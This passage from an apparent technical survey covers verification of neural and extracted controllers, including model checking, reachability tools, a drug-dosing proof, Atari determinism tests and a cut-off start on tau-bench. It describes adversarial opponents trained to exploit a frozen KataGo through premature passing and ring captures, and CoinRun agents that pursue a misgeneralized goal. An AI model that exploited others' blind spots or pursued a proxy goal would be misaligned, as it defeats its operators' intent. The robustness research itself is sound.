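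The objection does show that the controller of a broadly capable agent is evidence about its environment. The battery robot's two rules are compatible with both r = 0.9 and r = 0.1. But if a goal-accepting robot is optimal for goals of depth 201 and its choices give an estimate of 0.9, then r must be within a few hundredths of 0.9. The range of possible values narrows further as the robot handles longer goals.

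Richens and colleagues suggest using recovered models to check the safety of agents in environments that people cannot yet model themselves. This could be valuable, but they leave developing more scalable algorithms to future work. Small errors in a recovered model can also grow over a long run.

Even an incomplete model can help an engineer decide what to measure. If the robot's choices imply that r is 0.9 but a few visits to the new dock suggest 0.1, the robot's record at the old dock is a poor guide to its future at the new one. If the two figures agree, the engineer can spend the remaining time on what can't be inferred from the robot's choices, starting with d and the circuit in the wall.

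## Computed guarantees for extracted and neural controllers

Engineers can recover an environment model from a controller only in special cases, so researchers who want long-run figures usually start with a model someone has written. A computer can then calculate those figures for systems with millions of states, as a few lines of algebra did for the battery robot. The results are exact or have proved error bounds, but only for the model. How well they apply to a real system depends on where the model came from and whether anyone has checked it against that system.

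### Extract, check and retrain

Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020), in *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, write that an extracted controller on its own is "not sufficient to prove meaningful properties". This overlooks trace properties, such as never sending a certain command, but it is right about outcomes in the world. They therefore start with a POMDP that describes the task completely and a requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "avoid every obstacle until you reach the goal". Their procedure works as follows:

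1. Use the model to generate example runs, and train a recurrent network to imitate them.
2. Extract a finite-state controller by quantized bottleneck insertion, with a limit on the number of memory states.
3. Combine the controller with the POMDP into a Markov chain. A program called a probabilistic model checker then solves a system of linear equations to find the probability that the requirement holds.
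4. If the probability is too low, collect the pairs of environment state and memory state from which the requirement is likely to fail.
5. Look at the controller's choices in those pairs. If it chooses almost at random, train the network further on runs that start there. If it has clear preferences, allow more memory states.
6. Repeat. The experiments always used ten rounds of retraining.

The earlier five-state example shows how step 5 works. The controller that always goes "up" succeeds with probability 1/3, below the required 90%. Its choices aren't random, so more training data would not help, and the procedure adds a memory state instead. The new controller goes up first and then down, which meets the requirement.

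In one of the larger tests, an agent that sees only the walls next to it must escape a maze with 38 states. The extracted controller has five memory states and an expected cost of 23.0. An earlier method by the same group, with a hand-designed memory structure, used 11 memory states and had an expected cost of 100.2. Two existing POMDP solvers ran out of memory. In a maze with 23 states, the extracted controller has an expected cost of 13.3, while one of the solvers found a policy with a cost of 12.0. This gap is larger than the 2% within which Carr and colleagues place their results relative to the optimum.

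In the 2021 journal version, Carr and colleagues computed a probability of 0.97 that the controller reaches its goal without a collision on a 30 × 30 grid with fixed and moving obstacles. The model of this grid has about four million states. They had trained the network on runs from smaller grids, but this doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the model checker evaluates the controller on the 30 × 30 grid. The whole procedure took 17 hours, and a 40 × 40 grid exceeded the time limit.

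Some of these guarantees have no time limit. In one example, an agent on a 20 × 20 grid sometimes slips sideways and has to keep travelling between two places forever without hitting an obstacle. Its computed probability of success is 0.99. Simulation could not establish this directly, because each run has only finitely many steps.

Checking the loop can also take much less time than producing the controller. On a 5 × 5 grid, model checking took about 2 of the 312 seconds, while training took two thirds of the total. Building and checking the Markov chain takes much longer for models with more than a million states, which is why the 40 × 40 grid timed out.

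The guarantee applies to the extracted controller. Carr and colleagues warn that it does not carry over directly to the network, because extraction only approximates the network's behaviour. An engineer who wants the 0.97 guarantee has to use the extracted controller instead of the network.

All the models in these experiments describe invented tasks, mostly mazes and grids from earlier papers, so there was no physical system to compare them with. Carr and colleagues defend the grids as a minimal safety check, because a policy that fails in such a simple world is also unlikely to be safe in the real one. That is a good reason to reject controllers that fail, but a controller that passes may still be unsafe elsewhere. The procedure also uses the same model to generate the training runs and to check the result. If the model contained an error, the network would learn to rely on it and the check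 would not detect it.

### Lexpop and controllers with three memory states

Lexpop, the system that Hudák and colleagues built, trains its network by trial and error in a fast simulator generated from the model. The network learns from the observations it will actually have, whereas the network of Carr and colleagues imitates solutions to an easier task in which the agent can see the full state. Lexpop then extracts a controller, either with Alergia or with the substitute network described earlier, and the model checker Storm calculates the controller's exact value. Training takes about 23 minutes, and extraction takes between two and eight.

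The table compares the trained network, the controller extracted through the substitute network, and SAYNT, an earlier solver that works directly from the model and had 30 minutes per task. The first three rows are probabilities of success and the others are expected rewards. Higher is better in every row. Lexpop's figures are averages over the middle half of ten runs.

| Task | Environment states | Network, simulated | Controller, exact | SAYNT, exact |
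|---|---|---|---|---|
| intercept | 130,000 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| evade | 314,000 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| drone | 520,000 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| network, smaller | 17,000 | −7.36 | −7.70 | −10.45 |
| network, larger | 117,000 | −12.56 | −12.71 | −16.12 |
| maze | 4,800 | 8.86 | 8.54 | 8.59 |
| rocks | 11,000 | −48.17 | −48.70 | −36.91 |

Extraction slightly worsens performance in every row, but the extracted controller still clearly outperforms SAYNT on the five tasks with the most states. SAYNT performs much better on the rocks task, and the two are about equal on the maze.

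Every controller in the table has three memory states. Hudák and colleagues set this number as an upper limit, so it does not show how much memory the networks use. Alergia, which sets the number itself, produced controllers with between 4 and 20 memory states. These controllers had similar or slightly lower values and took up to six times as long to check.

A controller with three memory states can still have a very large table. The evade task has about 158,000 possible observations, so its table has roughly 474,000 entries. A person could not read all of them, and that alone makes it useful to have a machine calculate the consequences. The results show that on these tasks, the current observation and very little memory are enough to act almost as well as the network.

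The network's and controller's columns also measure slightly different things. Hudák and colleagues estimated the network's value from 512 parallel simulations, which they typically cut off after 600 steps, counting unfinished attempts as failures. The controller's value covers runs of any length.

Training discounted future rewards by a factor of 0.995 per step, which gives an effective horizon of 200 steps, but the tasks themselves have no discount. A factor of 0.99 changed the best policy too much, and 0.999 made learning unstable. Since Storm evaluates the undiscounted task, a controller that did well only in the short run would score poorly.

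The environment models come from a standard collection of test problems, and Hudák and colleagues enlarged two of them to make them harder. The drone is modelled as a set of transition probabilities. The value of 0.58 is exact for that model, but nobody has compared it with the flights of a real drone.

### Searching a family for its worst member

Lexpop can also look for one controller that works acceptably in every member of a family of environments. The differences between the environments may represent what the engineer doesn't know. Finding the worst of the battery robot's three docks takes three short calculations, but finding the worst of thousands of environments, each with tens of thousands of states, requires a specialized tool.

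Lexpop uses PAYNT, which searches the Markov chains that a controller induces across the family of environments. Training usually starts with six randomly chosen environments. After some training, Lexpop extracts a controller, PAYNT finds the environment in which that controller does worst, and Lexpop adds that environment to the training set. The network then trains again, with most of the simulated runs in the newest environment and the rest in the older ones, so that its performance in the older ones doesn't degrade. The cycle repeats for an hour.

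On a family of 3,200 versions of the drone task, each with up to 44,000 states, Lexpop's controllers had an average robust value of 0.59. A controller's robust value is its lowest probability of reaching the target in any version. An earlier method, RFPG, averaged 0.01 in the same time. The best single runs scored 0.62 for Lexpop and 0.04 for RFPG.

These numbers come from an uneven comparison. RFPG computes over the complete state space, and on this family it could not finish even one round of calculations with controllers of its normal size. Hudák and colleagues therefore restricted its controllers to a single memory state, while Lexpop's had between seven and ten. RFPG did better on two small families, for example by 299 to 295 on a rover task. The drone result is good evidence that Lexpop can handle larger models, but weak evidence that it would outperform RFPG if both had unlimited time.

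A good score on the training environments does not guarantee a good robust value. On a task with moving obstacles, Hudák and colleagues found a considerable gap between the network's score on its training environments and the extracted controller's score in the worst member of the family. On a large obstacle-avoidance task, this gap widened as the network improved.

Between these scores, the controller replaces the network and the whole family replaces the training set. To separate the effects of these changes, Hudák and colleagues trained a version of the substitute network that keeps its continuous memory. It matched the original network on the training environments, and they conclude that the limit on memory states causes the gap. The comparison covers only training environments, so it explains what extraction loses there but doesn't show how much more is lost in environments the network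 never trained in.

When Hudák and colleagues picked training environments at random from the drone family, training became unstable, and the robust value fell far below the training score with both extraction methods. With worst-case selection, training was steadier and the robust value was considerably higher.

Choosing training environments at random can fail when a trap is rare. Suppose 10 of the 3,200 environments contain a trap that the others lack. A random sample of 20 has only a 6% chance of including at least one of the ten, so the network would probably never learn to avoid the trap. The robust value depends on the controller's worst environment, so the trap's rarity does not reduce its effect. PAYNT would find an environment with the trap in the first round if that environment was the controller's worst case.

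This search is possible only because the family is an explicit list. For the drone task, Hudák and colleagues created the members themselves, partly by adding slippage and more starting positions. The value of 0.59 holds for all 3,200 versions but gives no lower limit for a version outside the family, such as one with stronger wind. To use the method on a real drone, someone would have to show that the drone's surroundings match a member of the family.

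### Reachable sets over a finite horizon

Other researchers verify neural networks without extracting a table. *Closing the Loop* by Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) describes a tool called CLIPPER for controllers without memory that observe the full state, for instance the position and speed of a vehicle. In each time step of length δ, the state x changes to

x′ = x + δ · (F(x) + B · u(x) + ε).

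Here u is the neural network, F describes how the system moves by itself, B describes the effect of the network's commands, and ε is a disturbance from a known range. The tool analyses u directly from the network's weights, so extraction errors cannot occur, but it still needs F, B and the range of ε.

A verification tool of this kind starts with a set of possible initial states, for example all positions within a metre of a given point. It calculates a region that must contain every state the system could reach after one step, then repeats the calculation from that region for each later step. If none of the regions contains an unsafe state and one of them lies entirely inside the goal, the system reaches the goal and is safe up to the last step calculated.

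The regions are usually larger than necessary because computing the exact set is too difficult. Suppose a system rotates its state by 45 degrees at each step, and the tool encloses the possible states in a box with horizontal and vertical sides. A square rotated by 45 degrees only fits into a box 1.41 times as wide. The tool must then treat every point in the larger box as possible, including corners the system can't reach, and rotate them all again. The true set stays the same size, but the box is 32 times as wide as the true set after ten steps and about 34 million times as wide after 50.

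An oversized region can include an unsafe state that the system would never reach. The result then does not show whether the system is safe.

CLIPPER reduces this problem in two ways. It can express later states in terms of the initial ones, which keeps track of how the coordinates depend on each other. It can also split a difficult calculation into cases, an approach called branch and bound, and the system is safe if it is safe in every case. One kind of split divides a region in half. Another applies to the many artificial neurons that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. If such a neuron's input could have either sign, CLIPPER can treat the two signs separately, which gives tighter bounds for each.

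Earlier tools for networks in isolation could split the initial region. Akinwande and colleagues also split regions at intermediate time steps. With the same number of cases, this made the final region 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller on the two systems they compared, but it took somewhat more computing time.

CLIPPER was tested on 12 problems from the 2025 edition of ARCH-COMP, a competition for verification tools. The systems include an aeroplane, a quadrotor and a docking spacecraft. Eight of the 12 requirements appear to hold, and CLIPPER certified six of them. Sampled runs indicated that the other four are violated, so there was nothing to certify, but CLIPPER computed the reachable regions. The next best tool, CORA, solved eight problems, though it was faster than CLIPPER on three and often gave tighter regions. No tool in the comparison solved the quadrotor or spacecraft problems.

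The problems cover between 10 and 50 steps. For a thermostat that takes a reading every minute, 50 steps is less than an hour. A calculation over finitely many steps can yield a guarantee for all time if a later region lies entirely inside the initial one, because the same argument then applies again from that point. The regions up to that point together form an invariant. But the computed regions have to shrink for this to happen, and the accumulating error enlarges them.

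The equations of motion come from the competition, which compares tools on the same equations, so the tests don't show whether the equations describe a real quadrotor. Akinwande and colleagues also follow the organizers in replacing the original continuous-time systems with a simple step-by-step approximation called forward Euler. They note that the approximate system behaves differently from the original in closed loop.

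The difference can be large even over 50 steps. A frictionless oscillator, x″ = −x, swings with constant amplitude. With forward Euler and a step of 0.1, each step multiplies the amplitude by √1.01, so after 50 steps the swing is 28% too wide. Here the approximation overstates the danger if the danger lies outside the swing, but in other systems it could hide a collision. An engineer could bound the error and include it in the range of ε.

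### A dosing guarantee for unlimited time

The proof for Sirman and colleagues' vancomycin controller avoids the accumulating error because it relies on the invariant described earlier instead of computing a sequence of regions. Vancomycin has a narrow safe range, since too much can damage the kidneys and too little leaves the infection untreated. The network takes the patient's current drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight as input, and outputs a dose every 12 hours.

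The condition on a single dose follows from the patient model. A dose D enters the blood at a rate kₐ, and the body removes the drug at a rate kₑ from a volume V. The concentration from this dose rises, peaks and then declines. In simplified form, the condition is that for every current concentration c up to the safe limit,

c + (D/V) · (kₐ/kₑ)^(−kₑ/(kₐ − kₑ)) ≤ safe limit.

The second term is the dose's peak contribution. The condition includes a margin because it does not account for any decline in the drug already in the blood.

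Sirman and colleagues divide the proof between two programs, neither of which could easily do the other's part. The network verifier Marabou checks that the network's doses satisfy the condition, which is feasible because the condition concerns one decision and is linear in the dose. The proof assistant Rocq checks the argument that extends the condition from one dose to any number, including all the mathematics of how the body absorbs and removes the drug.

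The guarantee rests on these assumptions about the patient:

- The body behaves like a single well-mixed compartment, although more accurate models with several compartments exist for vancomycin.
- The body removes the drug at a rate proportional to its concentration.
- The patient takes the drug by mouth and absorbs it at a steady rate constant. In practice, doctors give vancomycin for severe infections through a vein, because the gut absorbs very little of it.
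- The values of kₐ, kₑ and V are known for each patient and stay the same throughout treatment.
- The controller knows the exact concentration before every dose.
- Each dose reaches its peak before the next one, and the concentration starts at or below the limit.
- The patient is between 18 and 89 years old, weighs between 50 and 100 kilograms, and has a temperature and white blood cell count within stated ranges.

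A made-up patient shows how much the parameter values matter. Suppose kₐ is 1 per hour, kₑ is 0.1 per hour, V is 50 litres, the limit is 20 milligrams per litre and the current concentration is 8. The condition then allows a dose of about 775 milligrams. If V is really 40 litres, that dose raises the concentration to about 21, even after allowing for the decline of the earlier drug. This exceeds the limit, although the network and both proofs are unchanged.

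The proof assumes that kₑ stays constant, but Sirman and colleagues note that it depends on kidney function, and they cite a study in which 31.7% of patients on vancomycin suffered kidney damage. The treatment can therefore change kₑ, much as the cleaner's reaction to the robot changed r. A lower kₑ raises the peak concentration after each dose. Measuring the concentration before every dose helps by showing how much of the drug has built up, but it doesn't correct the prediction of the next peak.

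The guarantee also covers only overdoses, so a controller that always chose a dose of zero would satisfy the condition for every patient without treating any of them.

Sirman and colleagues chose the one-compartment model, which is standard in pharmacology, because it keeps the proof tractable. They trained the network on synthetic data that imitates doctors' decisions, and the proof takes each patient's parameters as given, so neither the training nor the proof tests the model against real patients.

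### Probabilistic verification of recurrent policies

All the guarantees so far require a full model of the environment's dynamics. Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, object that such a model is rarely available for complex tasks. They add that extracting a controller by discretizing a network's memory becomes impractical for large networks, because the number of possible codes grows exponentially. Hudák and colleagues largely avoid this problem by choosing the number of memory states directly, but their method still needs the model.

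Marzari and Marchesini ask a narrower question. Suppose a robot stands in front of an obstacle. Its next action depends on the current observation and on its memory vector, which depends on how it got there. Of the memory vectors it could have at this point, what share would make it drive into the obstacle?

The difficulty is to know which memory vectors can occur. Their method, RNN-ProVe, learns this from experience:

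1. During training, record the environment's state and the network's memory vector at each step.
2. Train a classifier on these records to judge whether a given memory vector could occur in a given state.
3. For the state of interest, draw a large number of memory vectors at random and keep those that the classifier accepts.
4. Count how many of them lead to the undesired action.

In a 4 × 4 grid, a method using exact knowledge of which memory vectors can occur gave a violation rate of 1.44% in 223 seconds. RNN-ProVe estimated 1.42% in 0.03 seconds. Without the classifier, its estimate was 23.87%, because most randomly drawn vectors never arise in practice. In an 8 × 8 grid, the rate was about 13% even though the agents had performed well in training, a problem that an average score would have hidden.

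The estimates come with a confidence level and a margin of error. For a 16 × 16 grid, RNN-ProVe gave a rate of 0.79% with 99% confidence and a margin of 2.6 percentage points, so the true rate could be between zero and 3.4%. The number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the margin. Detecting a violation rate of one in a million at this confidence level would take at least 2.6 trillion accepted samples, even with a perfect classifier. Marzari and Marchesini acknowledge that the method is poorly suited to very rare violations.

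Instead of using the full dynamics, the method relies on the assumptions that the training runs covered the relevant histories and that the classifier is as accurate on new memory vectors as it was on the held-out ones. Both assumptions can fail if the agent moves to a different environment, where it may reach the same obstacle with memories that never occurred in training. The user also needs to know which action is dangerous in which state, which is a small part of an environment model.

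The violation rate is not a long-run probability either, because it gives equal weight to every memory vector that the classifier accepts, however often the vector occurs, and does not account for how often the agent reaches the state in question. Calculating a long-run probability would require transition probabilities, which the method was designed not to need.

Marzari and Marchesini tested RNN-ProVe on simulated grids in which agents avoid obstacles or work together to push a box. The training records accurately describe those simulators, but no one has compared the simulators with physical robots.

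## Experiments that hold the controller fixed and change its surroundings

An experimenter who has no environment model can still put the same controller in two environments and compare the results. Researchers have done this with video games, simulated creatures, Go programs and language models. Some of the changes to the environment were small, such as occasionally repeating a button press, and some controllers went from performing very well to performing very badly.

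### Pruning the observations out of a machine

Danesh and colleagues ran the closest test on extracted machines. They used quantized bottleneck insertion to extract machines for seven Atari games and three control tasks, and then measured how much the machines' use of observations contributed to their scores. In these machines, most memory states always lead to the same next state. The exceptions are what Danesh and colleagues call decision points, where the next memory state depends on the observation. Their pruning test works as follows:

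1. Run the machine several times and count how often it takes each branch at each decision point.
2. Remove the least-used branch at a decision point. Whenever the machine would have taken it, make the machine take the most-used branch instead.
3. Play the game with the altered machine. If the score falls by more than a set tolerance, put the branch back.
4. Move on to the next branch, and continue until every branch has had its turn.

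A machine with no decision points left plays the same sequence of actions whatever it observes, which makes it an open-loop policy. The table shows results for the larger of the two code sizes tested.

| Task | Decision points before | Decision points after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 5 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Boxing | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Breakout | 5 | 0 | 404 | 404 |
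| Ms. Pac-Man | 34 | 0 | 3,060 | 3,080 |
| Pong | 2 | 0 | 21 | 21 |
| Seaquest | 18 | 0 | 2,580 | 2,580 |
| Space Invaders | 35 | 0 | 1,820 | 1,820 |
| Acrobot | 79 | 2 | −77.1 | −79.9 |
| CartPole | 7 | 2 | 500 | 500 |
| Lunar Lander | 249 | 230 | 204.9 | 197.3 |

Pruning turned all seven Atari machines into open-loop policies with no loss of score. The result was the same with the smaller code size and with networks trained by another learning algorithm, R2D2, which scored about 51,000 in Space Invaders instead of 1,820. Pruning removed few decision points from the Lunar Lander machine, which has to land a spacecraft under conditions that vary between runs. With the smaller code size, 184 of 195 remained.

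One decision point in Pong shows how the Atari machines used observations. It comes up once a round, and the observation determines which of three loops of actions follows. Danesh and colleagues compared two screens from this point and found them almost identical, except that the ball starts in a very slightly different position in even and odd rounds. The network had learned a separate routine for each case, although one routine was enough to win every round.

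Unsurprisingly, a good open-loop policy exists for these games. Each game started from the same state and responded identically to the same actions, so a recording of any successful run would succeed again. Danesh and colleagues acknowledge this, but had expected the networks to use observations to build a more general policy. The pruned machines clearly rely on the game repeating itself, since a machine that ignores the screen can't adjust if the ball arrives a moment late.

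The original networks may be more adaptable than the pruned machines. Step 3 measures the score only in the unchanged game, so it removes branches that would help only after a disturbance. Danesh and colleagues did not measure how either version plays when the game is random. The contrast with Lunar Lander suggests that randomness makes observations necessary, but Lunar Lander differs from Pong in many other ways. Adding randomness to the same Atari games gives a cleaner comparison.

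### Random action repeats

The games are deterministic partly because their programmers expected a human player. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games*, explain that the console had no external source of randomness, so programmers relied on the player's reaction time, which was part of the environment they had in mind. They often advanced a number generator once per frame, even on the title screen, so that a person's delay before pressing start would change its state unpredictably. A computer player has no such delay and gets the same "random" numbers every time.

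In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) restored some randomness with sticky actions. At each step, the game has a 0.25 probability of repeating the player's previous action instead of executing the new one. If a player needs to switch actions 20 times, the chance that all 20 switches take effect immediately is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%.

They tested this on an algorithm called the Brute, which stores every history it has been through and follows the best one found so far, occasionally taking a random action to look for improvements. In a deterministic game, trying an action once is enough to know what it does. For comparison, they also tested DQN, a neural network that chooses actions from recent screen images.

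| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

In Asterix and Space Invaders, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN in the deterministic game and far less with sticky actions. DQN's score fell by at most 11% in any game. Someone choosing by the deterministic scores alone would have picked the wrong algorithm for Asterix with a little noise.

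Both algorithms learned afresh in each version of the game, so the experiment compares learning methods rather than fixed controllers. The Brute's low scores show that memorizing histories is a poor way to learn a random game, but they don't directly measure how well a sequence memorized in the deterministic game performs when the game changes.

Hausknecht and Stone tested how added randomness affected two agents' scores on 61 Atari games. An evolutionary algorithm had developed the first agent on deterministic games, where it memorized sequences of actions. The second had evolved on the same games with a random action substituted 0.5% of the time. With no randomness, the memorizing agent did better, but replacing just 0.5% of its actions with random ones drastically reduced its scores. At that rate, there is only a 0.7% chance that no action is replaced over 1,000 frames. Randomly repeating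 actions did as much damage to the memorizing agent as substituting random ones, but had very little effect on the second agent. Each game was evaluated only once in each setting, so the results are better evidence about the general pattern than about any one game.

Random starts expose memorization in a controller that is already fixed, but do little to prevent it during training. Hausknecht and Stone made the agents wait for up to 499 frames before playing, and the memorizing agent's score changed in every game except Pitfall, where it stayed at zero. A fixed sequence of actions that suits one start is out of step with the others. Machado and colleagues write that methods like the Brute still perform well with random starts. The two findings are compatible because an agent that trains with random starts can memorize a separate sequence for each one.

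*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) describes a limit of varied training, using CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels. The agents trained on many different levels, so they couldn't memorize a sequence of moves and had to react to obstacles, but the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the trained agents often ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles competently. Reaching the coin and reaching the end had been the same thing in training, so an agent pursuing either goal would have earned the same score. Agents ran past the coin less often when more of their training levels had it in a random place.

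### Networks that behave differently when coupled

In the Atari experiments, the environment determines whether a controller succeeds, but it can also determine what type of behaviour the controller shows. Researchers who evolve small neural networks to control simulated bodies have studied this since the 1990s, when Randall Beer began to describe an agent and its environment as two coupled dynamical systems. In a 2003 study, he evolved an agent that catches falling circles and avoids falling diamonds. He analysed the network, body and environment together before working out what the network contributed.

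Izquierdo and Buhrmann (2008) studied a small, fully connected network that could make a legged body walk and could also steer a body towards the source of a chemical. It had no separate module for each task and received no signal indicating which task it faced. Its connections stayed the same in both tasks, and feedback from the body and its surroundings determined which behaviour it produced.

In *The Dynamically Extended Mind*, Froese, Gershenson and Rosenblueth (2013) reduced the controller to a single artificial neuron. Each of their two agents is a disc with two motors and two sound sensors, and it emits a constant sound that the other can hear. An evolutionary algorithm rewarded pairs that moved close together and stayed there. Each agent started with three neurons. Froese and colleagues removed one, evolved the agents further until they recovered, and then removed another. The remaining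 neuron drives one motor, while the other motor runs at a constant speed.

The neuron's activation s follows the equation

τ · ds/dt = −s + w · σ(s + θ) + I,

where I is the input from the sensors, σ is an S-shaped function between 0 and 1, and τ, w and θ are fixed numbers. If I is constant, the neuron cannot oscillate. To oscillate, s would have to pass through some value once on the way up and again on the way down, but the equation allows only one direction of change at each value of s. An isolated neuron therefore always settles at a constant level, and in the simulation it did so quickly.

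When the two agents interact, I depends on where they are and which way they face. They spiral towards each other and collide, and each neuron's activation oscillates without ever repeating exactly. Froese and colleagues ran the pair for 3,000 units of time, ten times as long as the trials used for evolution, and calculated the largest Lyapunov exponent, which is the average rate at which two nearly identical runs drift apart. It was 0.091 for the interacting agent, and a positive value is a sign of chaos. For the isolated network it was −0.414, which means that the runs converge.

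They also ran the pair again with collisions switched off, so that the agents could pass through each other. The networks, bodies and starting positions were the same. The two runs were identical for about 175 units of time, because the agents had not yet touched. After that, the oscillation continued in the run with collisions, while in the other run the agents came to rest exactly on top of each other and both neurons settled at a constant level. Someone with the neuron's complete equation and a recording of the first 170 units could not have predicted which would happen without knowing whether the agents could collide.

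A critic may object that the environment is still only an input, and that the input I and the neuron's fixed rule for responding to it fully explain the neuron's behaviour. Beer's 1995 work seems to support this. He found that a two-neuron network, which cannot be chaotic alone, becomes chaotic when driven by a regular wave of the right strength and frequency. Froese and colleagues agree that this wave, which comes from outside and doesn't depend on the network, is not part of the system. They argue that their own agents are different, since each one's input depends on its own earlier movements and neither could produce the oscillation alone. They conclude that the interaction partly constitutes the neural activity, which is a claim about what a mind is made of.

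Predicting the neuron's behaviour doesn't require settling that dispute. The critic is right that anyone who recorded I and replayed it to an isolated neuron would see the same oscillation. But to record I, they would first have to run the whole loop or a model of it, so calling the environment an input doesn't supply the missing information.

The experiment shows only that such a case is possible. It examines one evolved pair, and Froese and colleagues say they did not search the range of solutions systematically and do not expect all coupled systems of this kind to behave as chaotically. Still, the same controller had different long-run outcomes with and without collisions, and one such case is enough to show that a controller alone does not always determine long-run behaviour.

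### An opponent trained against a fixed Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, and a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely. KataGo, a freely available program, plays far better than any human. It learned mostly by playing against itself. It combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and it plays better the more positions it examines per move.

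In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues froze KataGo and trained opponents to beat it. They could put any position into its network and see the response, but they did not use the network's weights. This is much like being able to look up any entry in a controller's table.

Training differed from normal self-play in two ways. The opponent learned only from its own moves in games against KataGo, so it learned to beat KataGo instead of imitating it. It also used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies when it searched ahead. As it started to win, it moved from early, weak versions of KataGo to stronger ones, and later to versions with more search.

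The first opponent won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead under the scoring rules in use. Training the opponent took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a simple rule that stopped KataGo from passing prematurely, and the opponent lost all of its next 1,000 games.

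A second opponent, trained against the version with the new rule, found a deeper weakness. It lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often recognizes the danger only one move before the capture. The same opponent also beats KataGo without the passing rule:

| Positions KataGo examines per move | Games | Opponent's win rate |
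|---|---|---|
| none beyond the current one | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helps, but not enough. The last figure comes from only 50 games, so it could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 84%. At that setting, a move can take over an hour on a good home computer, which makes it impractical as a defence in ordinary play.

The opponent beats KataGo but loses to amateurs. KataGo beats professionals, who beat amateurs, so its ability is hard to describe with a single number. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the opponent's strategy from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, without computer help. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

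KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had used it, but to the best of Wang and colleagues' knowledge, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before. Years of games against ordinary opponents had tested it in only part of its possible environment.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original opponent won less and less often, and it won none of 50 games against a version from May 2023. Wang and colleagues then trained the opponent further against the improved KataGo. The retrained opponent won 47% of 400 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. It still used a ring but built it slightly differently.

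Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by training new opponents against each defended program.

| Defence | Positions examined per move | New opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| training on ring positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| the same version, another opponent | 4,096 | 65% |
| training on ring positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
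| nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| the same version, another opponent | 512 | 81% |
| a different type of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

The 91% in the top row comes from a new trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then cannot take a stone back because of a rule against repeating positions. All the other opponents in the table used rings. Training the opponent that used the new trick took 6% of the computing used to train KataGo.

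In each of the nine rounds, KataGo trained until it could defend against the latest opponent, and a new opponent then trained against the improved KataGo. With a moderate amount of search, the final version could beat all the opponents it had trained against, but it had no general defence against rings. Tseng and colleagues found that the opponents differed mainly in the ring's size and position and in the stones inside it. Humans see these as minor variations and can defend against one as easily as another.

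One possible explanation for the weakness is that KataGo's network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, so it might have trouble recognizing a large ring. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a new Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached professional level but still lost to ring attacks. The opponent trained against the original KataGo won 2.5% of its games against the new program, which it had never played before, a high rate for such a weak player.

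David Wu, KataGo's developer, gives another explanation in a comment on the LessWrong version of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this research. Rings vary in size, in the space inside them, and in how they compete with neighbouring groups, so the number of combinations is enormous. Rings are also rare in self-play, which leaves too little data to learn from. He expects each new opponent to exploit one or two of the resulting flaws without discovering the others. If he is right, repairing the flaws one at a time will take a very long time.

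The defences helped somewhat. One opponent trained against the nine-round version won 81% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against a fixed attack takes less computing than finding a new one. Over the nine rounds, the attacking side used 18 times as much computing as the defending side. They suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, if attacks can be produced faster. They also mention methods that train against a population of strategies, and defences that keep updating while an attacker is learning. A program that keeps updating is no longer a fixed controller, so a table extracted from it would go out of date.

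Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues consider Go favourable to the defender, since the program is far stronger than humans, an attacker can only make legal moves, and the game is adversarial from the start. Both could be true, because self-play may create blind spots that other training methods avoid. Testing strong programs in other games would help to show whether Go programs are unusually vulnerable.

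The January 2025 version of Tseng and colleagues' paper still reports no defence that withstands newly trained opponents. Later that year, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* still cited the original attack as evidence that multi-agent policies are vulnerable. It also describes MADRID, which searches for situations that a fixed policy handles badly, without training an opponent. This search is much faster and works with any type of agent.

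### The same language model with different users

Researchers can also keep a language-model agent fixed and change the people or tools it deals with. In *τ-bench*, a 2024 test by Yao and colleagues, the agent works in customer service for a shop or an airline and can look up and change database records. A second language model plays the customer. When the researchers repeat a task, the request and the database stay the same, but the simulated customer phrases things differently.

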